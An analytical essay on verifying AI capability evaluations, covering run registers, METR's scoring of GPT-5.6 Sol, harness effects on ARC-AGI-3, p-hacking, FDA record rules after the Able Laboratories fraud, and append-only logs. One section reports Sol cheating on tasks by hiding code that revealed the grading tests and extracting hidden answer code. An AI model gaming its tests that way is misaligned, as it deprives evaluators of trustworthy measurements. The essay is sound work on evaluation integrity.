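Suppose a model's true success rate on 100 independent hacking tasks is 70%, and the threshold for extra safeguards is again 65%. A single run has about a 12% chance of scoring below the threshold. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance that at least one run does so is about 71%. The developer could then publish a run that fell below the threshold, with complete transcripts and correct arithmetic.

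Reporting the highest of many results is much less worrying in this kind of test. An attacker will also try different prompts and tools, so an evaluator who wants to know the worst case should search for the strongest performance. Luck may make the figure somewhat too high, but this errs on the side of caution.

Testing many variants is also a normal part of development. Singh and colleagues note that a developer often ends up with several candidates, each better at different tasks, and has to choose one. Using a test to make that choice is fine, but publishing the same result as a measurement of the winner is a problem. A fair procedure would choose the variant on one set of votes or tasks, test it on new ones, and publish the second score whatever it is. The company must also release that same variant.

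### What a register would have to list

A reader who knows only that a company tested 27 variants can suspect that it reported scores selectively, but can't correct for this without knowing how noisy each score is and how much the variants really differ. The run register therefore has to include the variants' results as well as their number.

| Entry for every run | Reason |
|---|---|
| Identifier and start time, assigned before any result | Counts aborted and withdrawn runs |
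| Fingerprint of the model (a short code computed from its files) | Shows whether two names stand for one model, and whether the company released it |
| Prompts, tools and settings | Separates repeats from changed tests |
| Purpose: development or final | Prevents a developer from choosing the official run afterwards |
| Planned size and stopping rule | Reveals runs that ended at a convenient moment |
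| Score, grading rule, and number of votes or attempts | Shows the spread of results and the noise in each |
| Final status, with the reason | Separates crashes from decisions |

With these entries, a reader can roughly correct the best variant's score for luck. Suppose a register lists ten variants that each took a 100-task test, with an average score of 50% and a standard error of 5 points in each score. If the standard deviation across the ten scores is also about 5 points, luck explains all the variation. Even if the best variant scored 58%, the most reasonable estimate of its true success rate is still about 50%.

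If the standard deviation is 10 points, the variance is 100. Noise accounts for 25 of that, so about three quarters of the variation is real. A best score of 65% is 15 points above the average, and keeping three quarters of that lead gives an estimate of about 61%. Both cases have ten variants, so the reader needs the losing variants' scores to know which correction to use.

Companies understandably object to a register of every variant tested on Chatbot Arena, since it could reveal unreleased products. To avoid this, the register could show code names and scores at first and add the company's name after launch. Arena already gives each anonymous model its own label and collects its votes, so it would have little extra to record. It could also list every variant without relying on developers to disclose them. The register would not cover tests that companies ran elsewhere, including most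 tests for dangerous capabilities.

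## How scoring choices changed GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon

Even if a verifier has a list of every run, the tester still decides how to turn the transcripts into a score. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published three results from the same set of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. Sol could handle tasks that take a person about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

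### The 50% time horizon

METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. This differs from how long the model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

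The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. For most tasks, METR paid skilled people to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. But of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, only 5 have a measured human time, and the rest have estimates.

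METR then fits a curve to the model's results. On a task that takes a person *t* hours, the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever the value of β. METR's software looks for the *h* and β that best fit the recorded passes and failures.

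If a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, *h* is longer than those tasks and METR has to extrapolate. Small changes in the pass rate then have large effects on *h*. The table below assumes a slope of β = 0.6, which is roughly what METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply. It also assumes that the curve passes exactly through the model's success rate on 16-hour tasks.

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Implied 50% time horizon |
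|---|---|
| 40% | 8 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 31 hours |
| 70% | 66 hours |
| 80% | 161 hours |
| 85% | 288 hours |

A scoring rule that raised the success rate from 40% to 85% would multiply the time horizon by 35. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and since May 2026 it has called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### Three ways to count cheating

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

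| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The three rules can give very different success rates on the same task. Suppose the model makes six attempts, solving the task honestly once, passing by cheating three times and failing twice. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the tester discards the cheating attempts and 67% if they count as successes. If it passes by cheating all six times, the rates are 0%, no data and 100%. METR reports that discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. This helps explain why the interval under that rule extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

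Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does within the rules, but it may understate what the model can do, since the model may have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its honest attempts at the same task, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means. Finding a bug in a test environment takes skill, and that skill matters to anyone worried about models escaping restrictions, but the task wasn't designed to measure it.

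METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Readers couldn't have seen the problem from the usual interval, which METR calculates by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the set but not for the choice of scoring rule. Both of the other estimates lie outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours.

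To judge whether Sol was dangerous, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate, but METR will still have to decide what to do when a model cheats on them.

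### How the transcripts exposed the choice

The automatic graders had marked runs as passes when Sol cheated successfully. A reader given only the passes and failures would have calculated a time horizon of over 270 hours and seen no sign that some runs could be scored differently.

METR found the cheating because it looks at how models get their results. According to METR, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged attempts and decide whether to change the scores. For Sol, METR also had access to the model's raw reasoning, where a plan to cheat may be easier to spot. If both the software and the staff missed an instance of cheating, it would still count as a success, so the 11.3-hour figure may be too high.

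Counting cheating as failure was already METR's standard method before it saw Sol's results. But the reviewers had to decide afterwards which attempts the rule covered, and the phrase "strategies disallowed by the task" leaves room for judgement. To check the 11.3-hour figure, a verifier would need the transcript of each flagged attempt, the original and new verdicts, and the reason for the change. METR's published summary doesn't include the number of flagged attempts. METR has a good reason not to release all the transcripts, because most of its tasks are private and publishing the transcripts would spoil those tasks for future tests.

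METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. A tester could therefore change the measured time horizon by adding one sentence about forbidden methods to the instructions.

### METR's correction of March 2026

Sol's measured time horizon depended on which attempts counted as successes, and the formula that converts successes into hours can also change the result. On 3 March 2026, METR lowered its 50% horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% after correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting.

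METR (2026) explained in a note on 20 March that the software had penalized steep slopes, so it fitted curves that were slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the measured horizon. In the example above, a 60% success rate on 16-hour tasks gives a horizon of 31 hours with a slope of 0.6, but 36 hours with a slope of 0.5. The penalty tended to shorten the horizons of weak models.

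Most of the reasonable alternative analyses in the note would have lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer at the time, had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. Using only METR's private tasks would have reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting curves with the same slope for every model gives a little over 8 hours, and this method best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

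As an experiment, the note counts all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower and move its 50% point to longer tasks. Removing those failures allowed a steeper curve, which shortened the horizon.

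Most of these alternatives fall within METR's very wide intervals. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. METR published the alternatives itself, and they don't show that it chose its method to get a high figure. But an analyst who wanted a lower figure for Opus 4.6 could have picked one of several defensible methods and reported only that one.

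### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

The harness can make an even larger difference. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize published both scores on the day the model launched.

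ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline results also used different reasoning effort levels for Astra. At "max", it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, respectively. Across six effort levels and two harnesses, Astra's 12 scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%.

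OpenAI had argued for such a change five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff had looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so it considers the higher score a better guide to real use.

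This is a good argument for a customer who will use the model with those settings. It is weaker for ranking models from different companies, because each company's features would affect the ranking. ARC Prize treats these as separate questions and has promised to report both results, with the harness labelled.

The labels matter because people tend to repeat scores without them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. The comparison is misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's improvement on the same harness was still very large.

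### Twelve analyses and one threshold

ARC Prize published all 12 of its scores. Psychologists have studied what happens when researchers try many analyses and report only one. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the choices people make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop, which cases to exclude and which measures to compare.

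To show how far this can go, "False-Positive Psychology" reported a real experiment in which students became nearly a year and a half younger after listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four". The published numbers were accurate and the result was statistically significant. The full account showed that the researchers had tested three songs but reported only two, collected many other measures, and checked the results after about every ten participants. The effect was significant only after they adjusted for the age of each participant's father.

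They also simulated experiments with no real effect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false positive, or finding an effect that doesn't exist. Simulated researchers who used four common kinds of flexibility and looked for any significant result found one 61% of the time. The three psychologists didn't think their colleagues were generally dishonest. In ambiguous cases, people easily persuade themselves that the choice with the better result is the right one. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall having done such things themselves and later naming the practice "p-hacking".

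In a safety test, a developer may prefer a score below a risk threshold. Suppose the developer has tried three prompts and can choose between two graders and two rules for excluding faulty attempts, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses. If each has an independent 10% chance of falling below the threshold, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. The developer can then publish that one with a reasonable explanation of its prompt, grader and exclusions.

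The true chance would be lower, because the 12 scores are not independent. They all describe one model on one set of tasks, and only changing the prompt produces new transcripts. Changing the grader or exclusion rule reuses the same transcripts, so if one score is well above the threshold, the others probably are too. If all 12 scores always agreed, the chance would be 10%.

| Correlation between any two scores | Chance that at least one of 12 is below the threshold |
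|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 21% |
| 1 | 10% |

These figures assume that the scores follow a joint normal distribution. Even at a correlation of 0.9, being able to choose the analysis doubles the chance of a reassuring result. Simmons and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where testing two related measures and their average raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Three independent tests would have raised it to about 14%.

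Some scoring choices have a predictable effect on a score. If a model often cheats successfully, counting those attempts as failures will always lower its score. A developer could know this in advance and would need to run only one analysis.

### What version control, frozen graders, change notes and preregistration reveal

A verifier who knew that 12 analyses had been run could ask for the other 11. Finding out that they exist is usually much harder. Four kinds of record help verifiers do this, but each is incomplete.

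| Record | What a verifier can learn from it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | What changed in the harness, prompts or scoring code between two results | Changes nobody saved; whether the tester had already seen a score |
| Frozen grader | Whether the model's answers changed or only the grading did | Faults in the grader itself |
| Dated change notes | Why someone made a change, and its effect on the score | Changes that nobody wrote down |
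| Preregistration | Where the final analysis departs from the plan | Trials that took place before the plan |

Version control software such as Git can show the differences between any two saved versions of a set of files. It is most useful if the run log records the code revision, as Inspect's logs do, because a verifier can then match each score to a version of the code. METR also numbers the versions of its task sets and still labels its older results Time Horizon 1.0, so readers can tell a change in the models from a change in the tasks.

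A developer freezes a grader by fixing its code, its instructions and any language model it uses before the final run, then keeping a working copy. If a score falls from 70% to 60% after changes to both the prompt and the grader, a verifier can apply the frozen grader to the new transcripts. A result of 69% would mean that nearly all of the drop came from the grading. If the grader uses a language model, this works only while that model remains available, so the developer also has to save the grader's verdicts.

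OpenAI's launch post for Astra shows why change notes are useful. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and later back. On OpenAI's version of a hacking test, Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

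OpenAI told Forlini that it made the fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the performance available to users. Some of the changes also helped its competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health test. The edits may well have been honest corrections, but readers could discover them only through an internet archive and a journalist's reporting. Vincent Sunn Chen, a benchmark researcher at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that the updates didn't surprise him, but that companies should report what has changed when they revise a score. METR, by contrast, recorded its correction with the date in the public change log, and it publishes its analysis code and data.

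A preregistration is a dated plan that testers file with someone else before they see the results. For an AI evaluation, it would specify the model version, harness, prompts, grader and number of attempts, as well as how to treat crashes and cheating and how to combine the results. Testers can't anticipate every trick a model may use, so the plan should also name who will decide unexpected cases. Ideally, those people would not know how their decisions affect the final score.

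The developer could still try all 12 analyses before registering the most convenient one. As a simple partial remedy, Simmons and colleagues suggest listing everything and including the word "only", as in "we tested only these three prompts". This is still an unverified statement, but leaving out a fourth prompt would make it false, which is riskier for the developer than saying nothing.

Simmons and colleagues were sceptical of relying on published data alone, partly because readers shouldn't have to redo an analysis to learn that its result depends on one choice. The same objection applies to relying on run logs alone. A verifier who has a week and 12 sets of scores will make more progress if they also have a two-page change history.

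### Repairs and convenient choices

Evaluators can reply that they need to be free to change tests. Broken tasks are common, as Kirgis and colleagues found in τ-Bench, and METR says its own tasks sometimes need fixing after the main test has begun. A rule against any change after the first result would force evaluators to publish scores they know are wrong. Simmons and colleagues also accept that some exclusions are necessary to interpret a result correctly.

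But even genuine repairs can bias a score. The third run of the hypothetical hacking test scored 60% against a threshold of 65%. Six of the tasks the model always solved might have given away the answer in an open file, and eight of the tasks it never solved might have been impossible because a necessary tool was missing. There would be a good case for removing each of these 14 faulty tasks.

| Tasks removed | Successes | Score |
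|---|---|---|
| None | 180 of 300 | 60.0% |
| The six that gave away the answer | 162 of 282 | 57.4% |
| The eight impossible ones | 180 of 276 | 65.2% |
| All 14 | 162 of 258 | 62.8% |

A developer who read only the successful attempts would find the six giveaways and publish 57.4%, while one who read only the failures would find the impossible tasks and cross the threshold. Both would have removed only faulty tasks, so to detect this bias a verifier needs a record of which transcripts the developer searched for faults, as well as the list of removed tasks. Companies have an obvious reason to search unevenly. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's score was surprisingly low, and it would have had less reason to do so if the score had been surprisingly high.

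The record should also give a reason that someone can check without knowing the score. Anyone with the files can confirm that a tool was missing, but it is much harder to confirm that a new prompt "better reflects normal use", and the developer may have come to believe this only after seeing how the prompt changed the result. The date of the change also helps, because a change made before the test can't be a response to the final results. METR chooses its harness and makes most adjustments on a small set of development tasks before it begins the larger test.

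A third check is whether the tester applied the change to every model. METR corrected its formula for all the models on its chart, including the leading one. ARC Prize kept both results rather than treating the Provider Adapter as a repair that replaced the old harness. If a company fixes a harness for its own model but compares the new score with a competitor's old one, the repair is unfair even if the fault was real.

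A verifier doesn't need to approve changes in advance. The developer can remove the 14 faulty tasks and publish 62.8% alongside the original 60%, with the reasons and dates for the change. Simmons and colleagues ask researchers who exclude data to do the same. If the reason for a change is harder to check, as with the new prompt, the developer can freeze the revised test and run it on tasks that weren't used to decide on the change.

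## How drug laboratories are made to keep every test result

Since 1978, US drug manufacturers have had to keep the test results they reject as well as those they report. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and inspects the factories that make them, enforces this rule. Drug laboratories therefore have decades of experience with a duty that is still new to AI developers.

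### Complete data

Before a company sells a batch of tablets, its laboratory tests samples from the batch. The results must fall within limits set beforehand, such as a minimum amount of the active ingredient. The US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 211.194) requires the laboratory's records to include "complete data derived from all tests" needed to show that the batch meets these limits.

For each test, the laboratory records where the sample came from, how much it weighed, the method, every graph and reading from the instruments, the calculations and the result. The person who did the test signs the record. A second person checks the original records for accuracy and completeness, and signs too. If the laboratory changes an established method, it must record the reason and the data showing that the new version is at least as accurate and reliable as the old one.

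Neighbouring sections of the code require the company to investigate any batch that misses one of its limits, along with other batches that may have the same fault. The company must also keep the records for at least a year after the batch expires and let inspectors read and copy them.

### The audit trail

A separate set of rules, 21 CFR Part 11, covers electronic records. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires companies to use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record each entry and each action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and companies must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself.

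FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the agency interprets these duties. (CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice, the body of rules that includes section 211.194.) This guidance isn't legally binding, but it cites the binding rule behind most of its advice. FDA defines an audit trail as a record that lets someone reconstruct how another record was created, modified or deleted. The audit trail also covers actions such as trying to log in to the system or rename a file.

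FDA also advises that the administrator who can alter files and settings should not be responsible for what the records contain. Staff who can change data must not share a login, because then nobody could tell who made a change. The agency advises whoever reviews a test result to review its audit trail at the same time.

Inspect's score history would not meet this standard, because anyone who can save the file can rewrite it.

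### Testing into compliance

Many drug tests use high-performance liquid chromatography. A chemist dissolves a sample and injects a little of it into a machine that separates the ingredients. The machine draws a graph with a peak for each ingredient, and software calculates the amount of each ingredient from the size of its peak.

A chemist who gets a failing result can inject the same sample again, prepare a new one, or reprocess the existing measurement. For example, moving the baseline from which the software measures a peak can make the peak appear larger or smaller. *Testing into compliance* means repeating a test until it passes and discarding the failures. It works because each repeat is another chance to pass by luck, which is also why the best of many variants scores well on Chatbot Arena.

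FDA prohibits testing into compliance, which means repeating tests until a batch passes, and its guidance covers less obvious versions of the practice. Before a series of tests, laboratories inject a standard solution to check that the machine is working. Some instead injected material from the batch they were about to test and called it a trial, which let them find out whether the batch would pass without having an official failure to explain. FDA treats such trial injections as a violation when they disguise testing into compliance. A laboratory that wants to check the machine with a real product should use well-characterised material from a different batch and follow a written procedure.

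A laboratory may reprocess data, but it must follow written procedures and keep every result, including those it replaced. FDA also expects laboratories to save the data from each injection as soon as it ends, including aborted injections, and to investigate why those were aborted. A laboratory may exclude a result that it can show to be wrong. The original result and the investigation that justified excluding it still go to the company's quality unit, which decides whether to release the batch.

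### Able Laboratories

FDA inspected Able Laboratories, a generic drug manufacturer in New Jersey with more than 400 employees, between 2 May and 1 July 2005. An employee had alerted the agency, according to the consultant R.D. McDowall in LCGC Europe's *How Able Are You?* (2007). Able had begun its own review in March, after recalling several products, and had found improper testing, according to FDAnews' *Able Laboratories Offers Consent Decree to FDA*.

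The inspectors compared Able's reports with the data in its chromatography software. Their list of observations (FDA, 2005) gives the original failing results beside the results Able had reported for the same batches.

| Product and test | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Atenolol, a heart drug: how much of one tablet's drug dissolved (at least 85% required) | 30.9% | 102.8% |
| Nitroglycerin, for chest pain: amount of drug, as a share of the intended amount | 75.8% | 101.5% |
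| Propoxyphene and acetaminophen, a painkiller: propoxyphene in one sample of the mixed powder | 238.5% | 103.2% |
| Prochlorperazine suppositories, for nausea: highest unknown impurity (at most 0.2% allowed) | 0.56% | 0.14% |

Some of the original results may have been laboratory errors. A powder sample could test at more than twice the intended amount of drug because of poor mixing or a weighing mistake. But the inspectors found no investigations of these results and no notes explaining the retests, so nobody could tell which failures were real.

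The inspectors also described how staff had replaced failing results. For one batch of the painkiller, an analyst changed the recorded weight of the sample until the result rose from 89.9% to 95.9%, which passed. The calculation divides the amount of drug found by the weight of the sample, so entering a weight about 6% too low would have been enough. For a batch of codeine tablets, an analyst kept changing the processing method until the measured variation between tablets fell from 8.3% to 5.5%. The limit was 6%, according to McDowall. In another case, staff cut and pasted the headings on printed graphs so the injections would appear to be in sequence.

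In March 2004, Able also asked FDA for permission to stop testing whether the painkiller's ingredients were evenly mixed. It submitted only passing results, although 12 of the batches had failing ones, including the sample at 238.5%. FDA approved the request six months later.

McDowall explains that the evidence survived because Able's software saved a new result each time someone reprocessed a measurement and never overwrote the old one. The inspectors could therefore follow each batch from its first result to the reported one. Able's quality unit could have done the same at any time, but it had not reviewed the audit trails.

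On 19 May, Able announced that it had suspended all shipments, and its share price fell by 75% in a day, according to the *Complaint* (2007) that the SEC, the US securities regulator, filed in a civil case against a former Able vice president. Able recalled all 3,184 of its batches and withdrew at least five applications for generic drugs. It filed for bankruptcy in July and sold nearly all its assets in December.

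By August 2007, six managers from Able's quality control department had pleaded guilty to conspiracy, according to Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007). In its *Information*, the document charging one supervisor, the Justice Department cited the rule on complete laboratory data. The vice president who had run quality control also pleaded guilty. The scheme had run since 1999, according to FDA's *Shashikant Shah* (2012), the order that barred him from working for drug applicants for five years. The SEC alleged that he made $909,000 by selling Able shares while knowing about the concealed results.

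### The equivalents in AI evaluation

Several of FDA's requirements have a close equivalent in AI testing.

| In a drug laboratory | In an AI evaluation | The equivalent duty |
|---|---|---|
| Trial injection from the batch under test | Pilot run on the model under test | Keep the result; where possible, check the equipment on something else |
| Aborted injection | Crashed or interrupted run | Save it as it happens and explain why it stopped |
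| Reprocessed result | Regraded transcript | Keep every version of the score |
| Result set aside as an error | Attempt or task left out of the score | Keep the original with the investigation that justified leaving it out |

In the hypothetical hacking test, rules like the FDA's would require the developer to keep the abandoned second run and show that the old prompt was faulty. Whoever decided whether to add safeguards would see both that run's 70% and the published 60%.

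For a pilot run, the closest thing to "a different batch" is a different model. A developer can use an older model to check that the harness works, without learning anything about the new one's score. But to find the prompts that bring out the new model's full ability, the developer has to use the new model itself, preferably on tasks that don't count towards the result.

Regrading an AI evaluation closely resembles reprocessing laboratory data, since both leave the raw data alone and change only how the number is calculated from it. The codeine result is equivalent to a score obtained by changing the grader until the score fell below a threshold. Inspect's batch command deletes the logs of failed runs by default, which would be hard to defend under FDA's guidance on aborted injections.

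### Where drug testing is different

Drug laboratories use settled methods, which they must show to be accurate and reproducible and can check against a solution of known strength. No AI evaluator has a model whose true hacking ability is known independently of the tests, so a second prompt may give a better measurement than the first. FDA says that most laboratory analyses should not regularly need reprocessing, whereas AI evaluators often have good reason to regrade transcripts. Requiring evaluators to keep and explain each repeat would not discourage careful testing the way a rule that treated every repeat as suspicious would.

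FDA also has legal powers that an outside verifier of AI evaluations usually lacks. Inspectors can enter a factory and copy any record that the manufacturing rules require, including an email that authorises the release of a batch. In its guide to laboratory inspections, FDA tells them to watch the laboratory at work and examine the raw data. Under US law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if its manufacturer did not follow the rules, so FDA can act on missing records without first proving that the drug is defective. A verifier who depends on an access agreement sees only what the developer has agreed to show, and a missing log may not breach that agreement or any law. Laws on AI record-keeping may change this for some developers.

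Finally, a drug company has to keep physical samples. For most products, it must store at least twice the quantity needed for the required tests (apart from those for sterility and fever-causing contaminants) until a year after the expiry date. At Able, two records gave different thicknesses for tablets from a batch made in 2001. One sheet listed 60 tablets between 0.330 and 0.334 inches thick, which matched a range that someone had written in the batch record by mistake. Measurements of stored tablets in June 2005 matched the corrected range, so the sheet was probably wrong.

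AI developers could do better than drug laboratories here, because a stored copy of a model, unlike a drug sample, does not decay and is not used up by tests. But a verifier who retests a model needs the original tasks, harness and grader as well as the model itself, whereas any competent laboratory can measure a tablet.

### Why violations continue

The rule on complete data was already more than 20 years old when the scheme at Able began. McDowall notes that FDA had found almost the same retesting practice at Barr Laboratories in the early 1990s. Problems with data integrity continued after Able collapsed. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) reports that FDA had issued a growing number of warning letters about them since 2014. Inspectors had found discarded results, "unofficial" tests, audit trails that staff had switched off, and batch records signed by people who had not done the review.

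The warning letters show that some companies break a retention rule even when they face inspections and criminal penalties. More letters don't necessarily mean more violations, because FDA may have been looking harder and electronic records may have made the evidence easier to find. The letters also can't be used to estimate how many laboratories follow the rules, or how many more would cheat without them.

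One reason is that the rule depends on staff to record each test. If a chemist runs an unofficial test on another machine, the official software may not capture it. Similarly, an evaluation log may miss a dangerous-capability test that a developer tried in a separate harness before starting the logged run. Switching off an audit trail is a similar problem. The audit-trail clause has been in force since 1997, but Gabriel Buta, writing for the industry society ISPE, describes it as among the industry's most under-implemented requirements for computer systems. FDA has also chosen not to strictly enforce some of Part 11's audit-trail provisions, though it still enforces the underlying record rules, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025).

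A second signature doesn't protect records if the reviewer is part of the scheme. At Able, the managers responsible for checking the records were directing their falsification. Inspections can also miss such a scheme. Redica's *Able Laboratories Inc*, an entry in a commercial database, lists FDA inspection observations from February 2005, less than three months before the inspection that exposed the fraud. The failing results were probably in the software by then, but someone had to compare them with the reports to find the fraud.

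FDA also recommends that laboratories use bound notebooks with numbered pages, or issue numbered forms and account for every one afterwards, so that missing records are noticed. Able had a procedure for issuing and logging numbered notebooks, and the inspectors found large, unexplained gaps in the numbers. They could not tell from the gaps what the missing notebooks had contained, or whether those notebooks had ever existed, but they could ask about specific missing numbers, whereas a deleted Inspect log would leave no such gap to ask about.

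## Applying append-only logs to evaluation runs

An append-only log is a list that its operator can add to but can't shorten or change without others being able to notice. The numbered pages of a laboratory notebook serve a similar purpose on paper. The best-known example of an append-only log is Certificate Transparency, a public system that records website certificates. A developer could log its evaluation runs in the same way.

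### Certificate Transparency

A website's certificate is a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key, so that a browser can check it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue them. In August 2011, someone used a false certificate for google.com, issued by the Dutch authority DigiNotar, to intercept the connections of users in Iran. According to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*, DigiNotar had known for more than a month that it had been hacked. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar had no complete record of them.

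Certificate authorities now send new certificates to public logs before issuing them. Each log returns a signed, time-stamped promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two of these promises, according to the Certificate Transparency project's website. Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, search the logs for certificates that nobody ordered. The logs have accepted about 2.56 billion certificates since 2013.

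Certificate Transparency logs are meant to let people find out when an authority issues a false certificate naming them, but they don't stop the authority from issuing it, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in the technical specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. They add that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. In *Transparency Overlays and Applications*, Chase and Meiklejohn (2016) showed formally how to attach such a log to other systems.

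### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer who publishes a transcript's hash can't later pass off an edited transcript as the original.

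A hash conceals its input only if the input is hard to guess. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical hacking test wants to put the third run's result in the log without revealing it yet. The number of successes lies between 0 and 300, so anyone could hash all 301 possibilities and see which one matches. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes the same problem in a public directory that lists encryption keys by email address. If the log contained plain hashes of the addresses, outsiders could test guesses on their own computers.

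The usual solution is a *commitment*. The developer picks a long random value *r*, keeps it secret and publishes H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function, *m* is the data and ‖ means joining the two together. Once the hash is published, the developer can no longer change *m*, but nobody else can learn *m* from the hash. To open the commitment, the developer reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches.

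If the developer destroys both *r* and the data, the entry stays in the log but nobody can open it. This helps when a company has to delete personal data. It also lets a developer withhold data and claim to have lost it, because outsiders can't tell the difference. Valsorda's directory therefore saves each original before adding its entry to the log.

### A tree of eight runs

Suppose the developer's log holds eight runs. Runs 1 to 3 are the hacking runs. Run 1 crashed, the engineer stopped run 2 at 70%, and run 3 produced the published 60%. Runs 4 to 8 test other skills. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root. This structure is a *Merkle tree*.

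```
               root
            /        \
       h1234          h5678
       /   \          /   \
     h12   h34      h56   h78
     / \   / \      / \   / \
    h1 h2 h3 h4    h5 h6 h7 h8
```

Certificate Transparency puts a 0 byte in front of an entry before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes. This prevents anyone from passing off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry.

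An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For run 2, the proof consists of the hashes h1, h34 and h5678. The verifier hashes the entry for run 2 to get h2, then combines it with h1 to get h12, with h34 to get h1234, and with h5678 to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the entry is in the tree. The verifier learns nothing about the contents of the other seven runs.

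Each doubling of the tree adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million runs needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If all 2.56 billion certificates were in a single tree, a proof would need at most 32 hashes.

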